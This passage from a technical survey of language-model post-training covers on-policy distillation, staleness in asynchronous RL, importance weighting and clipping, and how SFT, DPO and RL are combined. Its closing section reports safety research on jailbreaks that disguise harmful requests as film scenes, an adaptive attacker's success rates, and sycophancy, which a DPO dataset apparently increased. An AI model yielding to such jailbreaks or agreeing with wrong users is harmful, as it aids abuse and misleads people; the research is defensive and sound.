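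The worst case occurred because the learner, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher, Qwen3-8B, used different special tokens to end a response. Training suppressed the learner's end token without teaching it to use the teacher's, so its responses grew longer and became repetitive. The teacher did not correct this because it tends to continue repetition already in the text. The two models' predictions therefore still matched closely while the responses became useless. Using the same end token for both models, or leaving it out of the loss, solved the problem. A mismatch at one position can also affect other positions, because they all share the same weights. In real batches, only about half of the sampled tokens moved in the direction of their own signal.

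*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) likewise treats low overlap between the teacher's and learner's likely tokens as a sign that the learner will have trouble using the teacher's guidance. One remedy is brief SFT on the teacher's responses before distillation, which makes the teacher's preferred tokens more likely. Zhang and colleagues also tried switching to forward KL only where the learner gave those tokens too little probability. This raised average maths accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points over distillation on sampled tokens, and using forward KL at every position did no better.

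Even when the learner can follow the teacher, doing so may not help it solve the problem. In a study first released in May 2026, Armandpour and colleagues estimated how each possible next token changed the learner's chance of reaching the right answer, by sampling many continuations from that token. They measured the cosine between the update that would most improve this chance and the update that distillation would make, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the average cosine was about 0.03. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 0.058 on wrong responses and 0.001 on right ones.

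They think this is because many disagreements between teacher and learner concern style, such as whether to write "four" or "4". When a response is already going well, there is little else for the teacher to change. The best teacher also varied. For a learner with 0.6 billion parameters, the same model with a correct solution in its prompt gave better guidance than any larger model. On BoolQ, Qwen3-8B guided the 1.7-billion-parameter learner about as well as the best form of self-distillation. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a learner can use only guidance close enough to its own way of reasoning. They trained no models to test this, but the results suggest concentrating distillation on failed responses.

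### How much comes from the teacher?

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, doubt that the teacher's knowledge matters much. They checked whether the teacher's signal on the final answer was positive for correct answers and negative for incorrect ones. The signal had the wrong sign 31% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 51% of the time with a 235-billion-parameter teacher, because the larger teacher gave nearly every answer a negative signal. Yet Qwen3-1.7B improved about as much when it trained only on responses with the wrong sign as when it trained only on those with the right sign.

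Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and applied a fixed penalty to the 20% of sampled tokens that were least probable under the learner. This worked about as well as distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher. Using a larger penalty where the learner was less certain raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 13.4% to 48.9%, compared with 32.1% for distillation. They conclude that distillation helps largely by suppressing unlikely tokens, which requires no teacher.

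Thinking was also off in these experiments, and the untrained model scores 46.6% with it on. The penalty may therefore bring out the model's existing reasoning more efficiently than the teacher does. But it can't explain Shenfeld and colleagues' results on questions about the natural disasters of 2025. Their model could answer none of those questions before training, and penalizing its own unlikely tokens could not have given it the facts, which must have come from the text in the teacher's prompt.

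## Training on outdated samples

Online reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation are designed to train on responses from the current model, but in large training runs, many responses come from a slightly older version. Staleness is the number of updates between the version that generated a response and the version that trains on it.

### Where the delay builds up

PPO and GRPO already create some staleness when they make several updates on one batch. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compares 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. For all three algorithms tested, average accuracy fell as the number of updates rose, even though at least 80% of the tokens still passed the paper's on-policy check.

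Asynchronous systems, which generate and train in parallel, add more staleness. In a synchronous system, the next update has to wait for the slowest response in the batch, so a few long answers can leave most of the GPUs idle, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured 97 seconds per update for synchronous training and 26 seconds for asynchronous training on the same number of GPUs. But in asynchronous training, the model has changed by the time a response reaches the trainer. The change is largest for long answers and for agents that make many tool calls. Some systems load new weights in the middle of a response, so several versions of the model each generate part of it.

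Li and colleagues split this delay into two parts. Let $v_t$ be the version that wrote token $t$, $c$ the trainer's version when the response was complete, and $j$ the version that trains on it:

$$\text{staleness} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{during generation}} + \underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{waiting in the queue}}$$

Suppose version 10 generated the first half of a response, version 12 generated the second half while the trainer was also at version 12, and the trainer used the response at version 17. The average staleness is 6 versions, with 1 from generation and 5 from waiting.

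In the asynchronous runs, the delay from generation stayed fairly steady while the delay from waiting in the queue grew, because the system produced responses faster than the trainer could use them. If 60 prompts are in the queue and each update uses 12, a new prompt waits about five updates. This backlog has no benefit, since the trainer is already working at full speed.

Their method, PACE, discards responses when the queue exceeds a target size, ranking them by "effective staleness". This measure counts staleness from waiting in the queue in full, but discounts staleness from generation if newer weights still give the beginning of the response similar probabilities. Without the discount, discarding the stalest responses first would bias training towards easy problems, because hard problems tend to take longer to answer. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests.

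| Training | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen3-4B, with a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| PACE, ranking by plain staleness | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE, ranking by effective staleness | 41.3% | 47.9% |

PACE took 28 seconds per update, so it kept nearly all of the speed. However, the figures come from each run's best checkpoint, and with the code tool, the plain asynchronous run had half as many GPUs for generation as PACE.

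### Different probabilities from the same weights

Even a new sample can be slightly off-policy, because developers usually generate text with one program and train with another. The two programs add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a maths answer. After "The problem states", the most likely next token was "that" in the generating program but a colon and a line break in the training program, although both used the same weights.

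Most of the differences are tiny, but they can make a training run fail. To isolate their effect, the paper introduces a generating program that matches the training program exactly and compares it with vLLM, a standard program for generating text. The test used REINFORCE with a single update per batch on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training reward rose to 0.57 and then fell to 0.26 with vLLM, but reached 0.75 with the matching program. In a separate test with GRPO on a smaller model, the usual clipping rule did not prevent the damage.

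The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which sub-networks process a token, and the error then spreads through the later layers. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several remedies, including using a number format with finer rounding and training each token on the same sub-networks that the generating program chose for it.

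### Correcting for old samples

The standard correction is the importance ratio, the current model's probability for a response divided by the probability under the version that generated it:

$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Weighting each old sample by its ratio gives the right average for any quantity $f(y)$, such as a response's contribution to the gradient:

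$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho(y)f(y)\big]=\sum_y\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big]$$

This works only if the old version could have produced everything the current one can.

Suppose training has raised a response's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, so each old sample of it gets a weight of 10. The response appears once on average among 100 old samples, and its weighted count of ten matches the average count among 100 new samples. But 37% of batches of 100 old samples don't contain it at all, compared with about one in 38,000 batches of 100 new samples. The weighted estimate of the response's frequency has 11 times the variance of an estimate from new samples, so it needs 11 times as many samples to be equally precise.

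Long responses make this much worse, because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the response's weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) measures the damage with the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted samples a batch is worth:

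$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one response in a batch of 64 has an importance weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to 33, and if that one weight is 21,000, it falls to 1. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the effective fraction of the samples is at most $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, so it is at most 5% when the KL divergence between the current and old policies is 3.

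Ratios can also correct for the numerical mismatch between the generating and training programs, but they have the same difficulty here. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated that exact token-by-token correction in a mixture-of-experts model raised the bound on the gradient's error to more than 20 times its level without correction. Developers therefore often cap the ratio. A fixed cap mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about. If the training program doubles a token's odds relative to the generating program, the ratio is 1.9 for a token to which the training program gives a probability of 10%, but only 1.01 for one to which it gives 99%. Yu and colleagues cap the change in odds instead, which gave the best average maths score on all three models they tested.

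### What clipping discards

PPO and GRPO use a ratio $\rho_t$ for each token and limit its effect through clipping. With $A_t$ for the advantage, the objective for a token is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage already has a ratio above 1.2, the objective is flat and the token contributes nothing to the update. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.8. But if a token with a negative advantage has become more likely, it keeps its full ratio, so the update can push it back down. Clipping therefore blocks further movement in the direction training has already taken, but allows a reversal.

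The limits are proportional to a token's starting probability, so they leave rare tokens little room to change. A good token that started at 20% stops contributing above 24%, and one that started at 0.1% stops above 0.12%. A token that started at 90% can never reach the upper limit.

Discarding these contributions makes the update less noisy but biased, so its average differs from the on-policy update however large the batch is. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that clipping each response's ratio separately leaves a bias even with unlimited group sizes. It proposes scaling down a group's weights only when their average exceeds a cap, so that the bias disappears as the group grows.

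*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) shows the trade-off in an extreme case, with a staleness of 1,024. The usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2 discarded many tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned well at first and then collapsed. The old responses evidently still contained useful information, but the looser limits also let through harmful updates.

Clipping may matter more than importance weighting. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes an experiment on a method that computes one importance ratio per response. With clipping kept in place, the learning curves with and without the importance weights mostly overlapped.

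### Token ratios and whole-response ratios

GRPO's per-token ratio corrects for how likely the current model is to choose a token given the preceding text, but not for how likely it is to produce that preceding text. Suppose an older version of the model often started a problem with a bad method that the current version avoids. The ratio is low for the words that introduce the method, but close to 1 for the routine algebra that follows. GRPO therefore trains on the algebra at nearly full weight, although the current model would rarely use the method that leads to it.

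Multiplying all the token ratios in a response together removes the bias that comes from using them separately, but leads to weights like 21,000. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the two methods as ends of a spectrum, where token ratios have low variance but are biased, and whole-response ratios are unbiased but have high variance.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO from 2025, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, as *HISPO* (2026) sets out:

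$$s(y)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

For the 1,000-token response, taking the root gives 1.01 instead of 21,000. The result is stable but still biased, because the root removes most of the correction. GSPO also clips entire responses, and according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), it discards a much larger share of tokens than GRPO does.

### When staleness leads to collapse

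Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, examined how much staleness GRPO can tolerate with no correction beyond its normal clipping. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems. The copy of the model that generated samples received new weights every $S$ updates, and the learning rate $\eta$ stayed constant within each run. They counted an abrupt, severe drop in reward as a collapse. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

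| Updates between refreshes ($S$) | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=2\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run with a product $S\eta$ of $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run with $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. Further runs with the larger model at $S=32$ were stable up to $2.56\times10^{-6}$, so the boundary lies between that value and $3.2\times10^{-6}$. Doubling the time between refreshes therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate.

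A likely reason is that the optimiser rescales gradients, so the size of each step depends mainly on the learning rate. After $S$ updates, the model can have moved at most about a constant times $S\eta$ from the version that generated its data. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the error in the update grows no faster than this distance. Their explanation of how the error persists across refreshes and ends in collapse depends on further assumptions, which they have not tested.

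The grid is too coarse to establish exactly how the highest stable learning rate depends on $S$. For the larger Llama, raising $S$ from 8 to 32 lowered that rate by a factor of between 2 and 6. The factor would be 4 if the product of $S$ and the highest stable learning rate were constant.

The time of collapse depended on the learning rate but not on $S$. Runs that collapsed always did so when the number of updates times the learning rate reached $3.2\times10^{-5}$. A lower learning rate may therefore only postpone a collapse. At $S=32$, a run with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ looked fine for about 300 updates before it failed, while one with a rate of $8\times10^{-8}$ was still stable after about 1,400. The system recorded collapses only at refreshes, so the true times may have varied more than the table shows.

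Qwen3-8B, tested only at $S=16$, trained for twice as long before becoming unstable at the same learning rates, and was stable at $10^{-7}$. Most settings were run only once, although three runs of the larger Llama at $S=32$ gave consistent results. All the experiments used maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, so the thresholds may not apply to chat or agents.

### Correcting the advantage as well

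An importance ratio adjusts how much an old token counts, but the estimate of whether the token was good can also be outdated. Suppose an older version of a model stopped to check its work but usually checked it incorrectly. Its samples make the decision to check look like a mistake, even if the current model would check correctly and reach the right answer.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, correct both the weight and the advantage. Their method uses PPO's value function. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in its predicted reward after token $t$, with the actual reward replacing the prediction at the end. Ordinary PPO, with the settings they use, adds up the changes from token $t$ onwards. COPC weights the later changes by their clipped ratios $\bar\rho_j$:

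$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j$$

For example, the first of three tokens raises the predicted reward from 0.5 to 0.6, the second lowers it to 0.2, and the third ends in failure with a reward of 0. The changes are +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, so ordinary PPO gives the first token an advantage of −0.5, their sum. If the current model is half as likely to choose the second token as the model that generated the sample, the ratio for that token is 0.5, which COPC clips to 0.8. The first token's advantage becomes −0.42, so it is penalized less for a mistake the current model would make less often. COPC also leaves tokens with ratios outside 0.80 to 1.28 out of the model update.

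The two corrections interact because their errors multiply. If the weight is off by $\Delta$ and the advantage by $e$, the error in their product is

$$(\rho+\Delta)(A+e)-\rho A=\Delta A+\rho e+\Delta e$$

In tests at three levels of sample staleness, a looser advantage correction improved results when the rule for dropping tokens was strict and worsened them when that rule was loose.

The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with a code tool and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on question answering with a search tool. The maximum staleness was 8 for maths and 14 for search.

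| Asynchronous method | Maths | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| AReaL, the strongest rival | 48.3% | 41.8% |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.1% | 40.8% |
| COPC | 50.3% | 44.6% |

On the search task, the full COPC method remained stable, but most of the other methods collapsed late in training, as did COPC without its advantage correction.

COPC also remained stable at a staleness of 64, with about the same final accuracy as at 8, but Hu and colleagues report this only for one maths competition, the 2025 AIME. On maths, each COPC update took 239 seconds, compared with 411 for synchronous PPO, so COPC was 1.7 times as fast. The speedup comes from asynchronous training, and ordinary asynchronous PPO was just as fast, so COPC's contribution is better accuracy and stability with almost no added time.

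### How much staleness is too much

The amount of staleness that training can tolerate varies between setups. With COPC's default learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a staleness of 64, the product of the two is $6.4\times10^{-5}$, 20 times the lowest value at which GRPO collapsed in Song and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differ, but it suggests that a good correction can raise the limit considerably. *GAC* (2026), which controls how closely successive gradients align, supports this. At a staleness of 16, it brought Qwen3-8B to 53.7% on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training, while other corrections fell 4 to 5 points behind. At 32, it remained stable, but GRPO without it collapsed. The loss and the task also matter, since semi-online DPO did well on maths with refreshes only every 100 updates but was unstable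 on chat at that interval.

Collapse can be hard to predict. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the reward often improved before it crashed. They also measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients. At high learning rates it stayed elevated for much of the run, but near the stability boundary it fell to the level of a healthy run and rose again only shortly before the collapse. KL divergence may not reveal the problem either. In one of the GRPO runs in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the estimated divergence between the old and updated policies looked normal for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

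Effective sample size and average response length look more useful to monitor. When effective sample size falls, a few responses dominate the update, and the method in *Stable Asynchrony* adjusts the learning rate accordingly. *Beyond Precision* (2026) identifies a sudden increase in average response length as an early sign of instability in runs with numerical mismatch. Lowering the learning rate at that point kept training stable across the model sizes tested, and gave better peak performance than importance weighting with a constant learning rate.

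## Combining demonstrations, fixed preferences and fresh samples

Demonstrations can teach a model responses that it would almost never sample, fixed comparisons are easy to reuse, and fresh samples reveal the model's current mistakes. Most developers therefore use several kinds of data in sequence. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes SFT as introducing abilities and reinforcement learning as sharpening them. The sequence can repeat. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on a small set of demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning, then with SFT on the resulting model's best outputs, and then with reinforcement learning again. Developers of image generators use a similar order. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten of their technical reports and finds SFT followed by reinforcement learning in all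 of them, usually with both DPO and GRPO.

### What each stage is for

Zhao and colleagues distinguish stages by their effect on what they call effective support. This is the set of next-token choices, each in its context, that make up at least a share $\epsilon$ of the model's behaviour. A stage can have three roles:

- **Support expansion** brings useful choices above the threshold.
- **Policy reshaping** shifts probability among choices that are already above it.
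- **Behavioural consolidation** preserves useful behaviour through later stages, or transfers it to another model.

If $\epsilon$ is 1%, raising the probability of a good choice from 0.1% to 2% is expansion, and raising it from 2% to 60% is reshaping. Zhao and colleagues expect outside data to be better for expansion and the model's own samples for reshaping.

This predicts well when reinforcement learning needs demonstrations first. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning alone raised an NVIDIA model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, from 86.9% to 92.1%. The model could already solve most of these tasks, so its samples contained plenty of successes to reinforce. In Chu and colleagues' card game, by contrast, the original model's samples contained nothing to reward, so it needed SFT first.

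Zhao and colleagues' framework is too loose to predict a result in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Further SFT on a stronger model's responses made the Olmo model worse, but DPO on the same responses, paired with ones from a much weaker model, made it better. Reinforcement learning also achieved more after this DPO than directly after SFT. The framework allows both SFT and preference training to expand or reshape, and has a separate term, support attrition, for lost abilities, so the opposite result would have fitted it equally well.

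Measuring effective support wouldn't answer the question, because any particular long context is too rare for the choices after it to pass a usable threshold. Zhao and colleagues present the framework as a way to compare methods, not as a measurement scheme.

### When old pairs work better than fresh ones

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that the better source of DPO pairs depends on the model. They trained five models for two rounds, each using either UltraFeedback responses written by other models or new responses from the model being trained. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and the change after one round, in percentage points.

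| Model | Before | UltraFeedback pairs | Own pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on UltraFeedback | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | +1.8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | −0.5 | −0.8 | 22% |

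Training Llama on preference pairs made from its own outputs was three times as effective as training it on UltraFeedback. For Zephyr, its own pairs were less than half as effective as UltraFeedback at first, but four times as effective after a round of training on UltraFeedback. Zephyr reached 33.3% when trained on UltraFeedback first and its own pairs second, compared with 19.2% when trained on its own pairs in both rounds.

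Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs diverse data to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality data to refine its responses. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama pairs added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data.

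To locate the boundary between the two stages, they take two responses from the model and two from the dataset for each prompt, and have the preference model compare each of the first two with each of the others. The last column of the table gives the share of these comparisons that the model's own responses won. Below 50%, the rule is to train on the dataset, and above 50%, on the model's own pairs. (The paper's formula for this score has the two counts the wrong way round, but its algorithm and results fit the version given here.)

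The rule takes little work to apply and selected the better source in every row of the table. But it measures only quality, not diversity, so it doesn't test the claim about diversity. The rule would presumably also have selected Llama's responses over Zephyr's own in the first round, when the two were about equally effective. Only Zephyr crossed the boundary, so the evidence for a sequence of stages comes from one model. The changes for the three weakest models are also small. The Olmo developers found that AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points when they repeated the test.

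The rule failed in two other cases. Zephyr scored 58% after a round on its own pairs, yet a second round on UltraFeedback added 8.5 points, while a second round on its own pairs added only 5.5. With SLiC-HF, another loss for preference pairs, Llama scored 66% after a round on UltraFeedback, but a second round on its own pairs cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

### One objective for every source

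Training in stages wastes data. SFT can't use incorrect demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then ignores the correct ones and usually discards its own samples after a few updates. Cheng and colleagues designed cross-behavior policy optimization (CBPO) to train on all of these with one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CBPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big(\log\rho_\theta(y)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log\hat Z(x)\Big)^2$$

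As before, $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's. The loss is zero when this ratio equals $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/\hat Z(x)$, which is the ratio for the optimal policy in DPO's derivation, with $Z(x)$ replaced by an estimate $\hat Z(x)$. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt so that $Z(x)$ cancels. CBPO instead computes $\hat Z(x)$ before training by averaging $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over 24 responses from the starting model to each prompt.

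Suppose a quarter of those responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and $\beta=1$. Then $\hat Z$ is 1.43, and the loss pulls each correct response towards 1.9 times its original probability and each wrong one towards 0.7 times. The source determines which responses receive a target, but the target for a given response is the same whether a person, another model or an old version of the learner wrote it, so CBPO needs no importance ratios.

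The targets also limit what the model can learn from demonstrations. With rewards between 0 and 1, no target exceeds $e^{1/\beta}$ times the original probability, so a demonstration that the model would almost never write can teach it a new method only if the model generalises from it.

Cheng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on about 16,000 maths problems. Each problem came with two correct and one incorrect solution from a larger model, and a program scored every response. The table compares CBPO's average accuracy on four maths tests with that of the best competing method for each kind of data. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, TBRM reuses old samples, and BRIDGE combines SFT and reinforcement learning.

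| Data | 1.7B: best rival | 1.7B: CBPO | 8B: best rival | 8B: CBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | 37.0% (DPO) | 38.3% | 61.9% (DPO) | 62.7% |
| Current samples | 41.4% (DAPO) | 41.8% | 67.7% (PPO) | 68.5% |
| Current and old samples | 42.3% (TBRM) | 42.7% | 69.2% (TBRM) | 69.3% |
| Demonstrations and samples | 43.1% (BRIDGE) | 44.6% | 70.5% (BRIDGE) | 72.8% |

The single loss has an advantage because it can use data that the two-stage pipeline discards. On the smaller model, SFT followed by DAPO reached 42.2%. CBPO with the same correct demonstrations and the same number of fresh samples reached 42.4%, so merging the two stages made almost no difference by itself. Adding the incorrect demonstrations raised accuracy to 42.7%, adding the starting model's responses raised it to 43.1%, and keeping all earlier samples raised it to 44.6%. Old samples did not reduce accuracy here, perhaps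 because their targets never change.

The reported margins of error are probably much too small. On the 2025 AIME test, each model gave 960 answers, so a standard deviation of 0.06 points across five training runs is only about half a correct answer. Random sampling alone should cause more variation than that. CBPO took about as much computing time as DAPO and half as much as PPO.

### Who writes and who judges in real pipelines

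The *Olmo 3* report and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) are unusually detailed about the sources of training data:

| Stage | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think: SFT | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Programs, for code and precise instructions; filters for the rest |
| Olmo 3 Think: DPO | A stronger and a weaker Qwen3 model | Nobody; the stronger model's response counts as better |
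| Olmo 3 Think: reinforcement learning | The current model | Mostly programs |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super: SFT | Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and others | Mostly automatic filters |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super: reinforcement learning | The current model | Programs and reward models |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super: training of specialists | Each specialist | Programs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a reward model |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super: on-policy distillation | The merged model | The specialists, token by token |

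Other models generated most of the demonstrations, and people did little of the judging directly. But NVIDIA did collect new preference data for the conversation specialist. NVIDIA's reward model compared that specialist's responses with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4.

Skipping the judge can make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 preference dataset with 125,000 unjudged pairs and 125,000 in which a GPT model chose the winner. DPO more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to a lower rate than training only on the unjudged ones.

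Olmo 3 Think also shows that a later training stage can undo gains from an earlier one. The 32-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1% after SFT to 78.6% after DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning to 74.2% after 750 steps and 69.1% after 2,300. By then, however, its score on a test of following precise instructions had risen from 34.4% to 68.1%.

NVIDIA guarded against such losses during distillation, because some abilities peaked within a few updates and then declined. The first 30 updates focused on abilities that improve quickly, such as reasoning and agent tasks, and the next 40 focused on chat and images. A frozen copy of the model from the end of the first phase then replaced the specialists as the teacher for tasks that had already improved, which pulled the model back whenever it drifted.

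DeepSeek used a different judge for tasks that a program can't check. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that grades its own responses against written criteria, while reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. This requires only a small set of human annotations, but the model may overlook the mistakes it tends to make. DeepSeek then distilled more than ten specialists into one model, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used for the previous version.

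### Choosing data in three situations

Suppose a company wants to improve a customer service assistant in three ways. The assistant should fill in an in-house refund form correctly, which it never does now. It should ask a question when a request is ambiguous, which it does 5% of the time. It should also give more helpful answers in general, but for this the company has only 20,000 human comparisons of an older model's answers.

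| | Refund form | Clarifying questions | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data to use | Demonstrations | Fresh samples | The old comparisons |
| Human labels | Many, unless a stronger model can write the demonstrations | A few hundred, to check the judge | About 500, to check the preference model |
| Generation | Little | A lot | Little at first |
| Engineering | Simple | Complex | Moderate |

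Reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward on the refund form. A stronger model with the form's instructions in its prompt may be able to write the demonstrations, so that people only have to check them. The company should then measure the success rate after SFT. At a rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 samples contain a success, but at 5%, 56% do, and training can switch to fresh samples. This stage needs no reward model because a program can check the form. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a reward model's errors could dominate the training signal.

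The starting model already asks clarifying questions often enough to train on fresh samples. People should first label a few hundred responses to check whether a judge model can reliably tell when a question was needed. Otherwise, training may produce an assistant that asks one every time. With 64 prompts per update, 16 responses per prompt and 500 tokens per response, 1,000 updates would take about 500 million generated tokens. The system also has to keep the copy of the model that generates responses reasonably up to date, though refreshing it every five or ten updates is probably enough. This is harder when tasks vary widely in length. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA gave software engineering its own reinforcement learning stage because those samples took so long that they delayed the rest. If this is too much engineering, one round of DPO on the starting model's own responses is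 a simpler first attempt.

For general helpfulness, the company can fit a preference model to most of the old comparisons and then apply Sun and colleagues' test. If the preference model scores the old answers above the assistant's own, DPO on the old pairs should come first. If it scores the assistant's answers higher, fresh samples look promising, but only if those scores are accurate. Five hundred new human comparisons of the assistant's current answers would be enough to measure the preference model's accuracy to within about 4 points, if it is around 70%. If it is nearly as accurate on these as on held-out old pairs, a few rounds of DPO with fresh responses are worth trying, with another check after each round. If it is much less accurate, or the company can't afford new labels, it is safer to stay with the old pairs and add a penalty for drift, as HyPO does. The penalty needs no new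 human labels but slows training considerably.

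## Consequences for safety training

Developers use safety training to make a model refuse harmful requests, resist manipulation and warn people of dangers, without making it less capable or less willing to help with harmless requests. Most chat models can already do these things when the prompt makes it easy. For example, a model may refuse a plain request for a phishing scam but write the same scam when asked for it as a film scene. Training only has to extend the model's existing behaviour to more prompts, so its own responses could be a good source of training data, and nobody needs to demonstrate refusals to it.

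### Learning from pairs of prompts

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to two prompts that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. In the usual version, the model answers the easier prompt, and SFT then trains it to give that saved answer to the harder one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the saved answers with on-policy distillation in May 2026. The learner responds to the harder prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the easier prompt, scores every token. They tried this on three problems:

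- **Sycophancy**, or agreeing with users who are wrong. The learner sees a multiple-choice question with a note such as "THE ANSWER IS C" next to it, where C is wrong. The teacher sees only the question.
- **Jailbreaks**, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The teacher sees the plain request.
- **Missing safety warnings.** A user asks for a toddler's snack with whole cherry tomatoes. Here the teacher has the longer prompt, which includes the fact that children under two should not eat them uncut.

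Each problem had three models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The table gives averages for the first two problems, and lower is better.

| | Before | SFT on saved answers | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model gives the user's wrong answer | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Fixed jailbreaks that succeed | 35% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Harmful requests that an adaptive attacker gets through | 97% | 5% | near 0% |

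The adaptive attacker is another model, trained with GRPO separately against each defended model. The paper gives inconsistent results for SFT in the last row. According to the abstract, SFT stops 87% of attacks, but according to the introduction, attacks succeed on 87% of requests. In the detailed results, attacks succeed on 12% and 4% of requests for the two Qwen models, and on 5% on average. On safety warnings, on-policy training beat SFT on two models and matched it on the third, although the test covered different areas of safety from the training data.

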